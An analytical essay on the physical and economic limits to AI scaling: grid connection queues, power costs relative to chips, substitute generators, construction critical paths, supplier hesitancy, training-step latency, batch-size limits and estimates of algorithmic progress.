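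Connecting to the grid takes time even when the equipment is ready. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* explains the process. The grid operator simulates how a new plant or data centre would change the flow of power at peak demand, then works out which lines and substations need upgrades and what they will cost. It handles requests in order of arrival. When a developer drops out after seeing the cost, the operator may have to repeat the study for projects later in the queue. The median wait for a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the median at about five years for plants that opened in 2025.

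About 2,600 gigawatts of American power plants and storage are waiting to connect to the grid, more than twice its current capacity. This figure greatly overstates both demand and future supply, because developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they made since 2000. Many file speculative requests, or several for the same project. In Texas, requests to connect data centres totalled 143.5 gigawatts in October 2025, though the state's main grid has never supplied more than 85.9 gigawatts in total. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in the queue, so that valuable projects could pay to connect first. An auction would cost almost nothing to set up, but it would require a change in the rules.

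In October 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs warned in a report that shortages like these could stall the AI race. Its banker Jason Tofsky wrote that "power is probably the forever bottleneck" (report summarized in Mills, 2026, *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*). Yet the bank also expects data centres' power demand to grow by 170% from 2025 to 2030, and companies to spend $7.6 trillion on computing, data centres and power from 2026 to 2031. If supply keeps up with most of that demand, capacity can more than double even if power is a permanent bottleneck.

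### What electricity costs compared with chips

The usual reply is that AI companies can pay far more for electricity than they do now. Patel estimates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, including the server, the network, the building and the power. If the price of power doubles, the total rises to about $1.50.

The extra 10 cents an hour equals the original power bill, so electricity makes up about 7% of the cost. Figures from the Memphis site support this. The site had at least 100,000 H100s and a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of everything else. At that power draw, 10 cents an hour is about 6.7 cents a kilowatt-hour, a reasonable price for a large industrial customer. American households paid an average of 18.19 cents a kilowatt-hour from January to August 2026, according to *Transformer shortages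 are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026).

| Price per kilowatt-hour | Power for one H100, per hour | Total cost of one H100, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 cents | $0.10 | $1.40 |
| 13.3 cents (double) | $0.20 | $1.50 |
| 18.2 cents (household average) | $0.27 | $1.57 |
| 33 cents (five times) | $0.50 | $1.80 |
| $1.00 (fifteen times) | $1.50 | $2.80 |

The price of power would have to rise fifteenfold to double the cost of the computing.

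An owner with chips ready to run would do better to pay double for electricity for the chips' whole life than to wait three months for cheap power, unless the chips can earn the lost rent later. Doubling the power price over a five-year life costs about $4,400 per chip. Patel has seen AI developers agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s. At that price, leaving a chip idle saves only 10 cents of electricity for each hour of lost rent, so the owner loses $4,400 in about 11 weeks.

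The same holds for building power plants. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks buyers can afford up to $3,500 for capacity they can get sooner. With 1.65 gigawatts of plant for each gigawatt of chips, as in the calculation above, the extra $2,000 per kilowatt comes to $3.3 billion on a project of about $50 billion.

However, being able to pay does not create supply, as the shortage of EUV machines shows. Paying more should work better for electricity, because many companies make many kinds of generators.

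### Substitutes for a large turbine

Patel goes through the alternatives, and Epoch AI's 2025 essay estimates the size of several.

| Source | Possible scale in the US by about 2030 | Cost and speed | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines, many based on jet engines | tens of gigawatts | some cost over 50% more than combined-cycle plants, but take 18–24 months instead of 36–48 | less efficient, noisy, polluting |
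| Piston and ship engines | tens of gigawatts | cost more than combined-cycle plants; many existing manufacturers | dirtier than combined-cycle plants |
| Fuel cells | tens of gigawatts | cost slightly more than combined-cycle plants; makers can expand quickly | few suppliers |
| Solar panels with batteries | about 40 gigawatts of steady supply | about two years off the grid | land, darkness, battery life |
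| Flexible use of the existing grid | 76–126 gigawatts | very little lost computing | needs new rules, untested at this scale |

The figures for engines, small turbines and fuel cells come from Patel, who gives no breakdown. His firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generating equipment and counts orders from data centres for hundreds of gigawatts. He expects about half of the capacity that companies add towards the end of the decade to have its own power on site. The cloud company Nebius already uses ship engines at a New Jersey data centre that serves Microsoft.

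An order does not guarantee delivery, and substitutes can become scarce too. Horton reports that portable turbines now take longer to get because so many data centres want them. Some buyers reserved large turbines between 2023 and 2025 and now charge others a premium for the power. Chevron ordered seven from GE Vernova about two years before it signed a contract to supply Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). A developer that buys power this way can skip the queue by taking a place that another buyer already held.

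Solar power doesn't depend on turbine makers. Americans installed about 40 gigawatts of panels in 2024, and five more years at that rate would add 200. Panels produce little or nothing for much of the day, so Epoch AI divides this capacity by five to estimate the steady supply, which gives about 40 gigawatts. At that ratio, a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 5 gigawatts of panels, covering 150 square kilometres, or two and a half times the area of Manhattan. The American Southwest has plenty of sunny land. Supplying power at night is harder because batteries usually run down after a few hours, and off-grid proposals include some gas generators as backup.

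The largest potential source of extra electricity is the grid's idle capacity, which would require hardly any new power plants. A grid has to meet demand on the hottest afternoon of the year, so much of it is unused the rest of the time. Epoch AI cites a study which found that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts more if new data centres cut their yearly use by 0.25%, with the cuts made when demand peaks. A 1% cut would raise that to 126 gigawatts.

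A 0.25% cut over a year is equivalent to losing 22 hours at full power, though in practice it would mean partial reductions over about 85 hours. An H100 that rents for $2.40 an hour would lose about $53 of its $21,000 annual rental income. Customers already tolerate interruptions of this size. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* notes that the lowest grade of data centre aims to run 99.671% of the time, which leaves 29 hours a year for failures.

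Developers would lose little by accepting power cuts, but contracts and regulations make them hard to arrange. PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed that new data centres agree to cuts in an emergency, and that the cuts become compulsory if too few volunteered. Data centre companies objected that existing customers faced no such duty, and utilities questioned PJM's authority. Google has agreed to use power flexibly in Indiana and Tennessee. Patel thinks that batteries and plants that run only at peak times could free about 200 gigawatts of grid capacity for data centres, but he admits that the regulation "is not easy".

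On-site power doesn't fully avoid the transformer shortage either. Epoch AI presents it as a way round the long waits for grid equipment. Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, replies that private networks work for sites of about 100 megawatts, but that a gigawatt site needs made-to-order high-voltage transformers whether or not it connects to the grid. This is a good objection for the largest campuses, but it matters less for inference, which companies can spread over many small sites. They can also split training runs, and EPRI reports that developers have synchronised training across data centres 15 to 50 miles apart.

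### What companies built in 2026

The record for 2026 is mixed. Horton cites Bloomberg's finding that only a third of the 12 gigawatts of data centre campuses planned for the year were under construction. Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres, had 0.3 gigawatts running in April, all in Abilene, Texas. Six more American sites were under construction, and over 9 gigawatts were planned by 2029. Kathryn Burke, who heads the American power business at the insurance firm Marsh, predicts that 50 to 60% of data centre projects will miss the one-to-two-year schedule that companies hope for.

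Yet Epoch AI reported in September that the record for a single AI data centre's power capacity had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The fastest projects show that money can get around a limited grid connection. When xAI's Memphis site opened in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts, so the company brought in 422 megawatts of gas turbines. It had the first 140 megawatts of the data centre running within 122 days.

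These reports are hard to reconcile with Patel's forecast of 20 gigawatts for the year. Smaller sites and extensions to existing ones may explain part of the difference, but if only 4 gigawatts of large campuses were under way in spring, his forecast was probably too high or counted something else. Epoch AI predicted in its essay that power shortages would add "months — but not years" to construction. In an earlier analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, it had expected power to be the first constraint to limit scaling. So far, many projects have run late, but total capacity has kept rising.

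Rents for older chips are indirect evidence that new chips were at least as scarce as power. If power had been much harder to get, cloud companies would have switched off their H100s and given the electricity to newer chips, which produce far more tokens per megawatt. Instead, Patel reported in March 2026 that H100 rents had gone up. However, a company can't swap thousands of machines overnight, and the balance may have changed since then.

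### Local opposition, air permits and household bills

Goldman Sachs counts 86 data centre projects that developers cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and links 76 of them directly to local opposition. The bank's warning is therefore partly about local opposition, which faster turbine production would not have resolved.

Opposition led New York State to impose a moratorium on new data centres in July. Two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, have proposed a national moratorium for sites above 20 megawatts. They object to AI's effects on jobs and safety as well as on the environment, so cleaner generators would address only some of their objections.

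Air pollution especially limits the quickest substitutes. In Memphis, xAI installed turbines before it had permits for them, reportedly without pollution controls. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. A company can buy filters or choose a site far from houses. Patel says that the Trump administration has made air permits much easier to get, and that developers can avoid a lot of red tape by going to Texas, Wyoming or New Mexico. Other developers are building in Australia, Malaysia and India. If one state refuses a data centre, the developer can usually build it elsewhere, but a national moratorium would leave American developers with only foreign sites.

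Household bills are the most widespread complaint, but the evidence on whether data centres raise them is mixed. The average household price rose by about 7% in a year, from 17.03 to 18.19 cents a kilowatt-hour. However, Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study which found that states with many data centres, such as Virginia, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. When the grid has spare capacity, new customers can lower everyone's price by sharing its fixed costs.

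That may be changing as spare capacity runs out. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale prices in early 2026 were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent market monitor blamed data centres for up to a quarter of the rise. Some observers instead blame forecasts by PJM, the region's grid operator, because prices rose much less in Texas, where the number of data centres is also growing. Bills can also rise because utilities that have to outbid data centres for transformers pass the cost on to customers, according to Dvorkin in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026).

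Developers can address this grievance by paying for the new plants and lines themselves, which Mills says the largest technology companies are considering. This would cost much less than the chips, but it may not win over the neighbours.

### China's growth in generation

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and roughly seven times as much as it did in 2000. American generation has barely grown since then. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has used this contrast to argue that China will win the AI race. Futurism's *Turtle and the Hare* quotes the technology writer Rui Ma, who said after a visit to China, "Energy is considered a solved problem."

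Epoch AI thinks US electricity supply stayed flat because Americans didn't want much more power, and doubts that the country was unable to build. If supply had been unable to keep up with demand, electricity would have become more expensive, but its inflation-adjusted price has hardly changed in twenty years. US utilities and manufacturers are now out of practice at expanding supply, which makes the first years of growth slow.

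China's example shows that a large country can add electricity generation as fast as AI needs it, so the American delays come from limits on capacity and permission rather than fundamental ones. But China has fewer and worse AI chips than the United States, and spare power stations can't make up for that.

### Data centres in orbit

Elon Musk proposes putting AI chips on satellites, where sunlight is plentiful and no county can refuse a permit. An obvious worry is heat, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry it away. A satellite can only radiate heat from its surface, at a rate of:

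P = εσAT⁴

A is the radiating area, T is its temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and ε measures how well the surface radiates, from 0 to 1. A flat panel at 45 °C with an ε of 0.9 radiates about 1,040 watts per square metre, counting both sides. Removing a gigawatt of heat would take about one square kilometre of radiator panels, and more in practice, since they also absorb some heat from the Sun and the Earth. Solar panels that turn 30% of sunlight into electricity would need about 2.4 square kilometres to supply the same gigawatt. Both are physically possible, but rockets would have to carry the panels into space.

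Patel's objections to data centres in orbit are mostly economic. Free electricity saves only about 7% of the cost in his H100 example. About 15% of newly installed Blackwell chips have to be plugged in again, sent back to Nvidia or otherwise fixed, which nobody can do cheaply in orbit. Testing the chips on the ground and then launching them might take six months, a tenth of a five-year working life. Large models also run across many chips at once, so the satellites would need laser links, which cost more than ordinary cables. Every chip in orbit would come from the same factories that can't make enough of them for data centres on Earth.

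## Time: which delays money can shorten and which it cannot

Most of the shortages described so far are delays, since the turbines, wafers and EUV machines will eventually arrive. How much time money can save depends largely on how many of the remaining tasks can be done at the same time.

### The price of finishing early

A project's critical path is the longest chain of tasks, measured in time, in which each task can't start until the one before it ends. The project can't finish faster than this chain. Extra shifts, more workers or express delivery shorten the project only if they shorten a task on the critical path.

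Suppose a developer wants to open a small data centre. Getting a permit takes 3 months, and construction, which has to wait for the permit, takes 8. The developer can order power equipment on the first day, but it takes 10 months to arrive. Installing the chips takes 3 months and requires both the building and the power equipment.

permit (3) + construction (8) + chips (3) = 14 months

power equipment (10) + chips (3) = 13 months

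The critical path consists of the permit, which the developer cannot pay to speed up, and construction. The developer can shorten construction to 5 months at $10 million per month saved, the wait for power equipment to 8 months at $15 million per month saved, and chip installation to 2 months for $20 million.

| Project length | Cheapest way to save the month | Cost of that month | Total extra cost |
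|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | none | none | none |
| 13 months | faster construction | $10 million | $10 million |
| 12 months | faster chip installation | $20 million | $30 million |
| 11 months | faster construction and power equipment | $25 million | $55 million |
| 10 months | faster construction and power equipment | $25 million | $80 million |
| 9 months | impossible at any price | | |

Each month saved costs at least as much as the one before, because the developer soon has to shorten both chains at the same time. Spending on the wrong task can also save no time. A developer who first paid $15 million for faster power equipment would still open after 14 months.

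At these prices, opening a large AI site months sooner would be a bargain. A gigawatt of capacity rents for $10–13 billion a year, so opening it a month early brings in about $1 billion. Developers therefore have good reason to pay for nearly every speedup available, which leaves them waiting mainly for things they can't speed up.

### Data centres and chip factories

Patel says a data centre takes less than a year to build, and that Amazon has finished some in eight months. The largest campuses take longer. The gigawatt-scale sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

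The best-known example of a fast build is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the investment firm BOND, quotes xAI as saying it was told to expect the project to take 24 months. It took 122 days, about half the time needed to build an average American house. xAI achieved this largely by avoiding the slowest tasks, moving into a former Electrolux appliance factory instead of constructing a building and bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for a large grid connection. Patel thinks a nearby gas line and water supply influenced the choice of site.

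Both shortcuts were necessary. In the example above, a developer who bought a finished building would save only one month, because the power equipment would still take 10 months. Since xAI didn't have to wait for a new shell or the grid, the pace at Colossus probably depended on how fast crews could install turbines, cooling and chips, which many people can do at once. xAI also saved time by not waiting for air permits. Other developers can copy the method only where a suitable building is idle. Colossus was also small when it opened, at about a seventh of a gigawatt.

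Larger sites need many more workers. About 5,000 people worked at the 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene at its peak. Patel's interviewer calculates that building 100 gigawatts the same way would take about 400,000 workers, in a country with roughly 800,000 electricians. Patel agrees that labour is a serious constraint and expects electricians' wages to double or triple again. He also expects builders to move much of the work into Asian factories, which would ship whole rows of servers with the power, cooling and network cables already attached. Factory crews can assemble these while other crews prepare the site, so the assembly no longer adds to the construction time. The first companies to try the new designs may face delays.

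A chip factory takes two to three years to build, by Patel's estimate, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three to five. The building is unusually demanding to construct. Stray particles ruin chips, so its ventilation replaces all the air every three seconds. A company can sometimes skip construction here too by buying an existing factory, as Micron did from a Taiwanese maker of older chips. But few such factories come up for sale, and a company can't quickly convert a processor factory to make memory.

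When AI needs new chip factories, they usually determine how soon new computing capacity is ready, because the data centres can be built in the meantime. If a factory takes 30 months and the data centre for its chips takes 12, the developer can start the data centre 18 months after the factory without causing a delay. Finishing the data centre in eight months would not bring the chips any sooner.

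### How long expertise takes to build

A chipmaker can expand output long before its new employees have the 20 years of training that some who make the argument say chipmaking expertise requires. That figure may be fair for the most experienced engineers, but not every new employee needs that much experience. Suppose every five specialists can train one newcomer a year to do useful work under supervision. The workforce then grows by 20% a year and doubles in about four years, even if full mastery takes 20.

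ASML's plan to raise its EUV capacity by 69% in two years also seems inconsistent with a 20-year limit. By building each machine faster, ASML can increase output without an equal increase in trained staff.

There is stronger evidence that whole organisations learn slowly. ASML had working EUV machines in the early 2010s, according to Patel, but needed another five to seven years to get them into mass production. He expects that China will still not have reached mass production in 2030, despite its many engineers and willingness to spend. He also thinks Elon Musk, who wants to build a giant chip factory, could put up the clean room in a year or two but could not quickly develop a manufacturing process.

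Much chipmaking expertise comes from running wafers through thousands of steps and finding out what went wrong. A newcomer can hire engineers away from TSMC, but this leaves TSMC with fewer, and the world's supply of expertise grows only as experienced engineers train others. Acquiring expertise therefore delays a new entrant much longer than an established company that wants to expand.

### Why suppliers expand late

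Construction accounts for only part of the wait for memory. Patel's firm began arguing in 2024 that reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, would need far more memory to keep track of what they had written. Patel says this took about a year to affect memory prices. Manufacturers took another three to six months to start building, and the factories take two years. The total delay is 39 to 42 months, of which 15 to 18 passed before construction began.

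The manufacturers had lost money in 2023, and a company that doubts a boom will last has good reason to hesitate. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion. Before subtracting that cost, it will earn $35 billion over its life if demand holds up and $5 billion if demand collapses. If p is the probability that demand holds up, the factory's expected earnings in billions of dollars are:

35p + 5(1 − p)

This exceeds the $20 billion cost only if p is above 50%. A manufacturer that puts p at 40% will not build, even if its customers are sure that demand will last.

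Now suppose a customer signs a contract that guarantees the manufacturer at least $14 billion. Expected earnings become 35p + 14(1 − p), and the factory is worth building if p is above 29%. The cautious manufacturer builds the factory, even though its forecast hasn't changed. The customer would lose $9 billion in a bust, but accepts the risk because it thinks a bust is unlikely.

Each company in the supply chain also tends to plan for somewhat less than its customer wants, so the shortfall grows at each step. Some plan for only half, according to Patel. A contract with one supplier does not correct the forecasts of all the others. Nvidia had about $90 billion of long-term contracts by March 2026 and was also negotiating three-year deals with memory makers.

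Nvidia got most of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity partly by committing early. Patel says Nvidia offered orders it could not cancel or return, possibly with deposits, well before Google and Amazon did. TSMC is wary of customers whose demand might suddenly fall, so it was keener to make Amazon's Graviton, an ordinary processor with steady sales, than Amazon's AI chip, Trainium. Google increased its requests several times within six weeks in 2025 and had to explain to TSMC why it needed so much. When Google later asked for still more, TSMC had almost nothing left to sell for 2026.

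A commitment helps only if the supplier believes the buyer can pay. According to Patel, companies refused to sign deals with OpenAI for about four months because they thought it didn't have the money. They became willing to sign after OpenAI raised $110 billion, although the technology for building data centres had hardly changed in those months.

This kind of delay comes from suppliers' doubts about future demand rather than physical limits, so a contract can end it as soon as both sides sign. But the contract can't recover the time already lost. A memory maker that decides to build in late 2026 will open its factory in late 2028, and its customers will face a capacity limit until then. Cautious suppliers are also sometimes right. If demand collapses, the factory will be empty even if a customer prepaid for it, and that customer will bear more of the loss.

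### Why training steps must follow one another

Even a developer with unlimited chips and power could not train a model instantly, because training proceeds in consecutive steps. At each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training software calculates how to change the parameters to reduce the prediction errors. The next step uses the changed parameters, so it can't start until they are ready. Within a step, the data passes through the model's layers in order, and the corrections then pass back through them in reverse.

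Many chips can share the work of one step, but adding chips can't make the steps run side by side. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law: as more processors join in, the total time approaches the time taken by the part they can't share. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, worked out this minimum for a training run:

t(min) = 4 × L × τ × D / b

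L is now the number of layers, D is the number of training tokens, and b is the number of tokens in a batch. Training therefore takes D / b steps. The latency, τ, is the shortest possible time for one matrix multiplication and the exchange of its results between chips. In the simplified model, each layer needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, which gives the factor of 4.

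If latency is 9 microseconds, the model has 100 layers and each batch contains 4 million tokens, a training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Training on 10 trillion tokens takes 2.5 million steps, or at least two and a half hours. Ten thousand H100s would need about a week to train a 100-billion-parameter model on that much text, so more chips could still make a run of this size much faster.

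The speed of light accounts for little of the 9 microseconds. About half is the 4.5 microseconds an A100 needs for even a tiny matrix multiplication, mostly overhead from starting the work. The rest allows for network delays. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think engineers could cut the total at most tenfold with connections similar to today's. That would leave 0.9 microseconds, in which a signal could travel only about 180 metres through optical fibre, so the physical size of the cluster would begin to matter.

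### When larger batches stop helping

A larger batch means fewer steps, and more chips can work on it at once. Each step averages the corrections suggested by all the text in the batch, which cancels out some of the random variation between passages. Once the average is accurate, more text adds little. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, tested a standard formula for this, which says how many tokens (D) and steps (S) a model needs to reach a given loss:

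D = D(min) × (1 + b / b(crit))

S = S(min) × (1 + b(crit) / b)

A training run needs the fewest tokens, D(min), when batches are very small, and the fewest steps, S(min), when they are enormous. The critical batch size, b(crit), is the batch size at which the run needs twice D(min) tokens and twice S(min) steps.

| Batch size, relative to critical | Tokens, relative to minimum | Steps, relative to minimum |
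|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Tokens cost money and steps take time, so the developer, like the builder of the data centre, can choose to spend more to finish sooner. Raising the batch size from the critical size to ten times that cuts the number of steps by 45% but takes 5.5 times as many tokens. There is a minimum number of steps that training needs, whatever the budget.

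The critical batch size grows with the scale of training, and Bergsma and colleagues found that it depends on the amount of data rather than the size of the model. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) reports that it rose with model size to the power of 0.47 when data grew in proportion. If that holds for much larger runs, a hundred times the data would allow batches about nine times as large, so the number of steps would still rise about 11-fold.

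Better methods can save training steps too. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found that the critical batch size changes during training, so they started with small batches and enlarged them as the critical size grew. With this method, a one-billion-parameter model reached a slightly lower loss in 43% fewer steps.

### The largest run that latency allows

Because each training step takes a minimum amount of time, a deadline limits the size of a training run. At 3.6 milliseconds a step, three months allows about 2.2 billion steps, or 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule for using compute efficiently is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model with about 440 trillion parameters. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Halving the latency would double both the number of tokens and the model size, so the maximum compute would quadruple.

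| Estimate | Main assumptions | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | three months, batches of 4 million tokens | 2 × 10³¹ |
| The same with a tenth of the latency | three months, batches of 4 million tokens | about 2 × 10³³ |
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, optimistic case | three months, batches that grow much faster with compute | up to 3 × 10³⁶ |
| Epoch AI | nine months, batches that grow with the cube root of model size | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

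Epoch AI allowed more time but counted eight multiplications per layer and longer delays between servers. The largest disagreement is over how fast batches can grow, which depends on how models learn. In the optimistic case, the largest run would take more energy than the world uses in a year, so latency would not be what limits training.

Training becomes less efficient long before it reaches the latency limit. As a developer divides a run among more chips, each does less of the work and spends more of its time exchanging data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that on H100s this starts to waste a substantial share of the chips' capacity at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Adding chips can still speed up the run, but each one contributes less. The threshold would rise to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP if the fast links that join eight H100s in a server joined every chip in the cluster.

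The largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If runs grew fourfold a year, they would reach 2 × 10²⁸ around the end of 2028 and 2 × 10³¹ around the end of 2033. Epoch AI expected power and chip supply to limit runs to about 2 × 10²⁹ in 2030, well below the latency limit. Money may also run out before runs reach the latency limit, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 H100 rental prices.

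Latency could matter sooner if developers run short of new text and train on the same text many times. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that smaller batches work better in that case, probably because their random variation helps keep the model from memorizing the text. In one experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a fairly long deadline, 16 GPUs with small batches reached a lower loss than more GPUs with large batches.

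Min extended the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of unique text. Getting nearly all the benefit of that text would take about 214 passes through it and 340 million training steps, which would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. At $2.40 per chip per hour, a price some developers have agreed to pay, the chips would cost about $2.9 billion. A large AI company could afford that far more easily than it could wait 22.6 years. In Min's simulation, dividing the model among eight times as many chips makes training 3.75 times faster, so it would still take six years, and dividing the model further doesn't speed up training.

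Min calls this example illustrative, because the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters and the largest text dataset had 3 billion tokens. A developer could also stop earlier or use larger batches and accept a somewhat higher loss. The six years are far from a fundamental limit. At 3.6 milliseconds each, 340 million steps would take two weeks, so most of the wait comes from how today's chips share work.

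## Better algorithms and software as a way around hardware limits

A developer that can't get more chips can still try to get more out of the ones it has. Those who expect AI to keep advancing argue that a model's abilities depend on effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency rises when new methods reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. If a new method needs a sixth as many FLOP, efficiency has risen sixfold, and the same chips can train a model that would previously have needed six times as much compute. "Algorithms" here includes the design of the model, the training procedure and the choice of training text.

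*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year. If a developer's hardware grew at that rate and its algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, its effective compute would grow 15-fold a year. If its hardware stopped growing, its effective compute would still grow sixfold a year. The table shows how much these results depend on the assumed sixfold rate.

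| Yearly growth in efficiency | Years to 1,000 times the effective compute, hardware growing 2.5-fold | The same, with fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.5 | never |
| 2-fold | 4.3 | 10 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 50-fold | 1.4 | 1.8 |

A complete stop in hardware growth would delay the developer by a little over a year at a sixfold rate and by nearly six years at a twofold rate.

Some gains beyond raw arithmetic speed come from hardware rather than algorithms. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than its 8-bit computing capacity. The extra growth came from better hardware rather than better software, because the index behind Li's figure, explained in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by their arithmetic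 speed.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

The sixfold rate is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Most AI tests are useful for only a year or two, because early models score close to zero on them and later ones close to 100%. To compare models over a longer period, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They then gave each model a number for capability and each test a number for difficulty, choosing the numbers that best reproduced the scores. On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

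To separate algorithms from compute, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the methods are the same and only the size of the training run differs, so the differences in capability show what compute alone contributes. They fitted this equation:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

F is the training compute in FLOP, k is the gain each time F is multiplied by e, and b is the quality of the algorithms. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Matching that yearly rise in b with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute each year.

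Small errors in k greatly change the estimated gain, because the formula divides by k inside an exponent. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a twentyfold yearly gain. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no gain to 50-fold, so it covers every row of the table above.

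The estimate also counts only training compute. The leading models from late 2024 onwards were reasoning models, which need more compute for every answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but required much more compute for inference. Part of the measured efficiency gain therefore came from moving work from training to inference, which still needs chips.

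### Leading models with modest training runs

Anthropic has since published more direct evidence. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosures, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. These included some that were the most capable available. The largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and two more years of four- to fivefold annual growth would have brought that to roughly 10²⁷. Kaplan attributes the difference to algorithmic progress, which he says has driven most of the growth in capability in recent years. He thinks a developer might remain among the leaders without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run.

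A run of that size needs far less power and far fewer chips than the limits allow. If H100s work at 30% of their peak speed, about 42,000 of them could finish it in three months. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, they would need about 63 megawatts, less than half of what xAI's Memphis site could draw when it opened.

But 63 megawatts is only about 2% of the three to four gigawatts that Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for. Much of the rest presumably serves customers. Kaplan also says that experiments, AI-written training text and reinforcement learning take huge amounts of compute, which he still considers perhaps the most important resource for AI research. So although Anthropic's figures show that a leading model no longer needs a record-breaking training run, a company with only 63 megawatts might still have been unable to develop such a model.

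The faster fall in OpenAI's loss since early 2026, which Cotra and Denain analysed, is less clearly evidence of better methods. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that it applied two years of research and unused compute at once when it solved the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits that explanation. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

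Anthropic's loss figures, which Kaplan published in reply, show a smaller acceleration. The loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, about 2.4 times as fast. Even that ratio somewhat overstates the acceleration, because the November figure is for an unreleased model.

Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses of 0.902 to 0.904, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, so reinforcement learning had raised the score more than better pretraining did. Conversely, 机器之心 reports METR's finding that since early 2026, OpenAI's progress on capability scores has sped up much less than its progress on loss.

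### Gains that need large amounts of compute

If algorithms work better with more compute, a limit on hardware will slow growth in both physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, the two factors in effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important algorithmic improvements up to 2023 did work better with more compute.

They began with an earlier estimate, also led by Ho, that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, they removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All together, they made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

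They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold with larger runs. They extrapolated this trend to the compute used for notable models in 2023 and got a 352-fold advantage. Including a better balance between parameters and training data, and some smaller improvements, the total gain was about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from the two changes whose benefits grew with compute.

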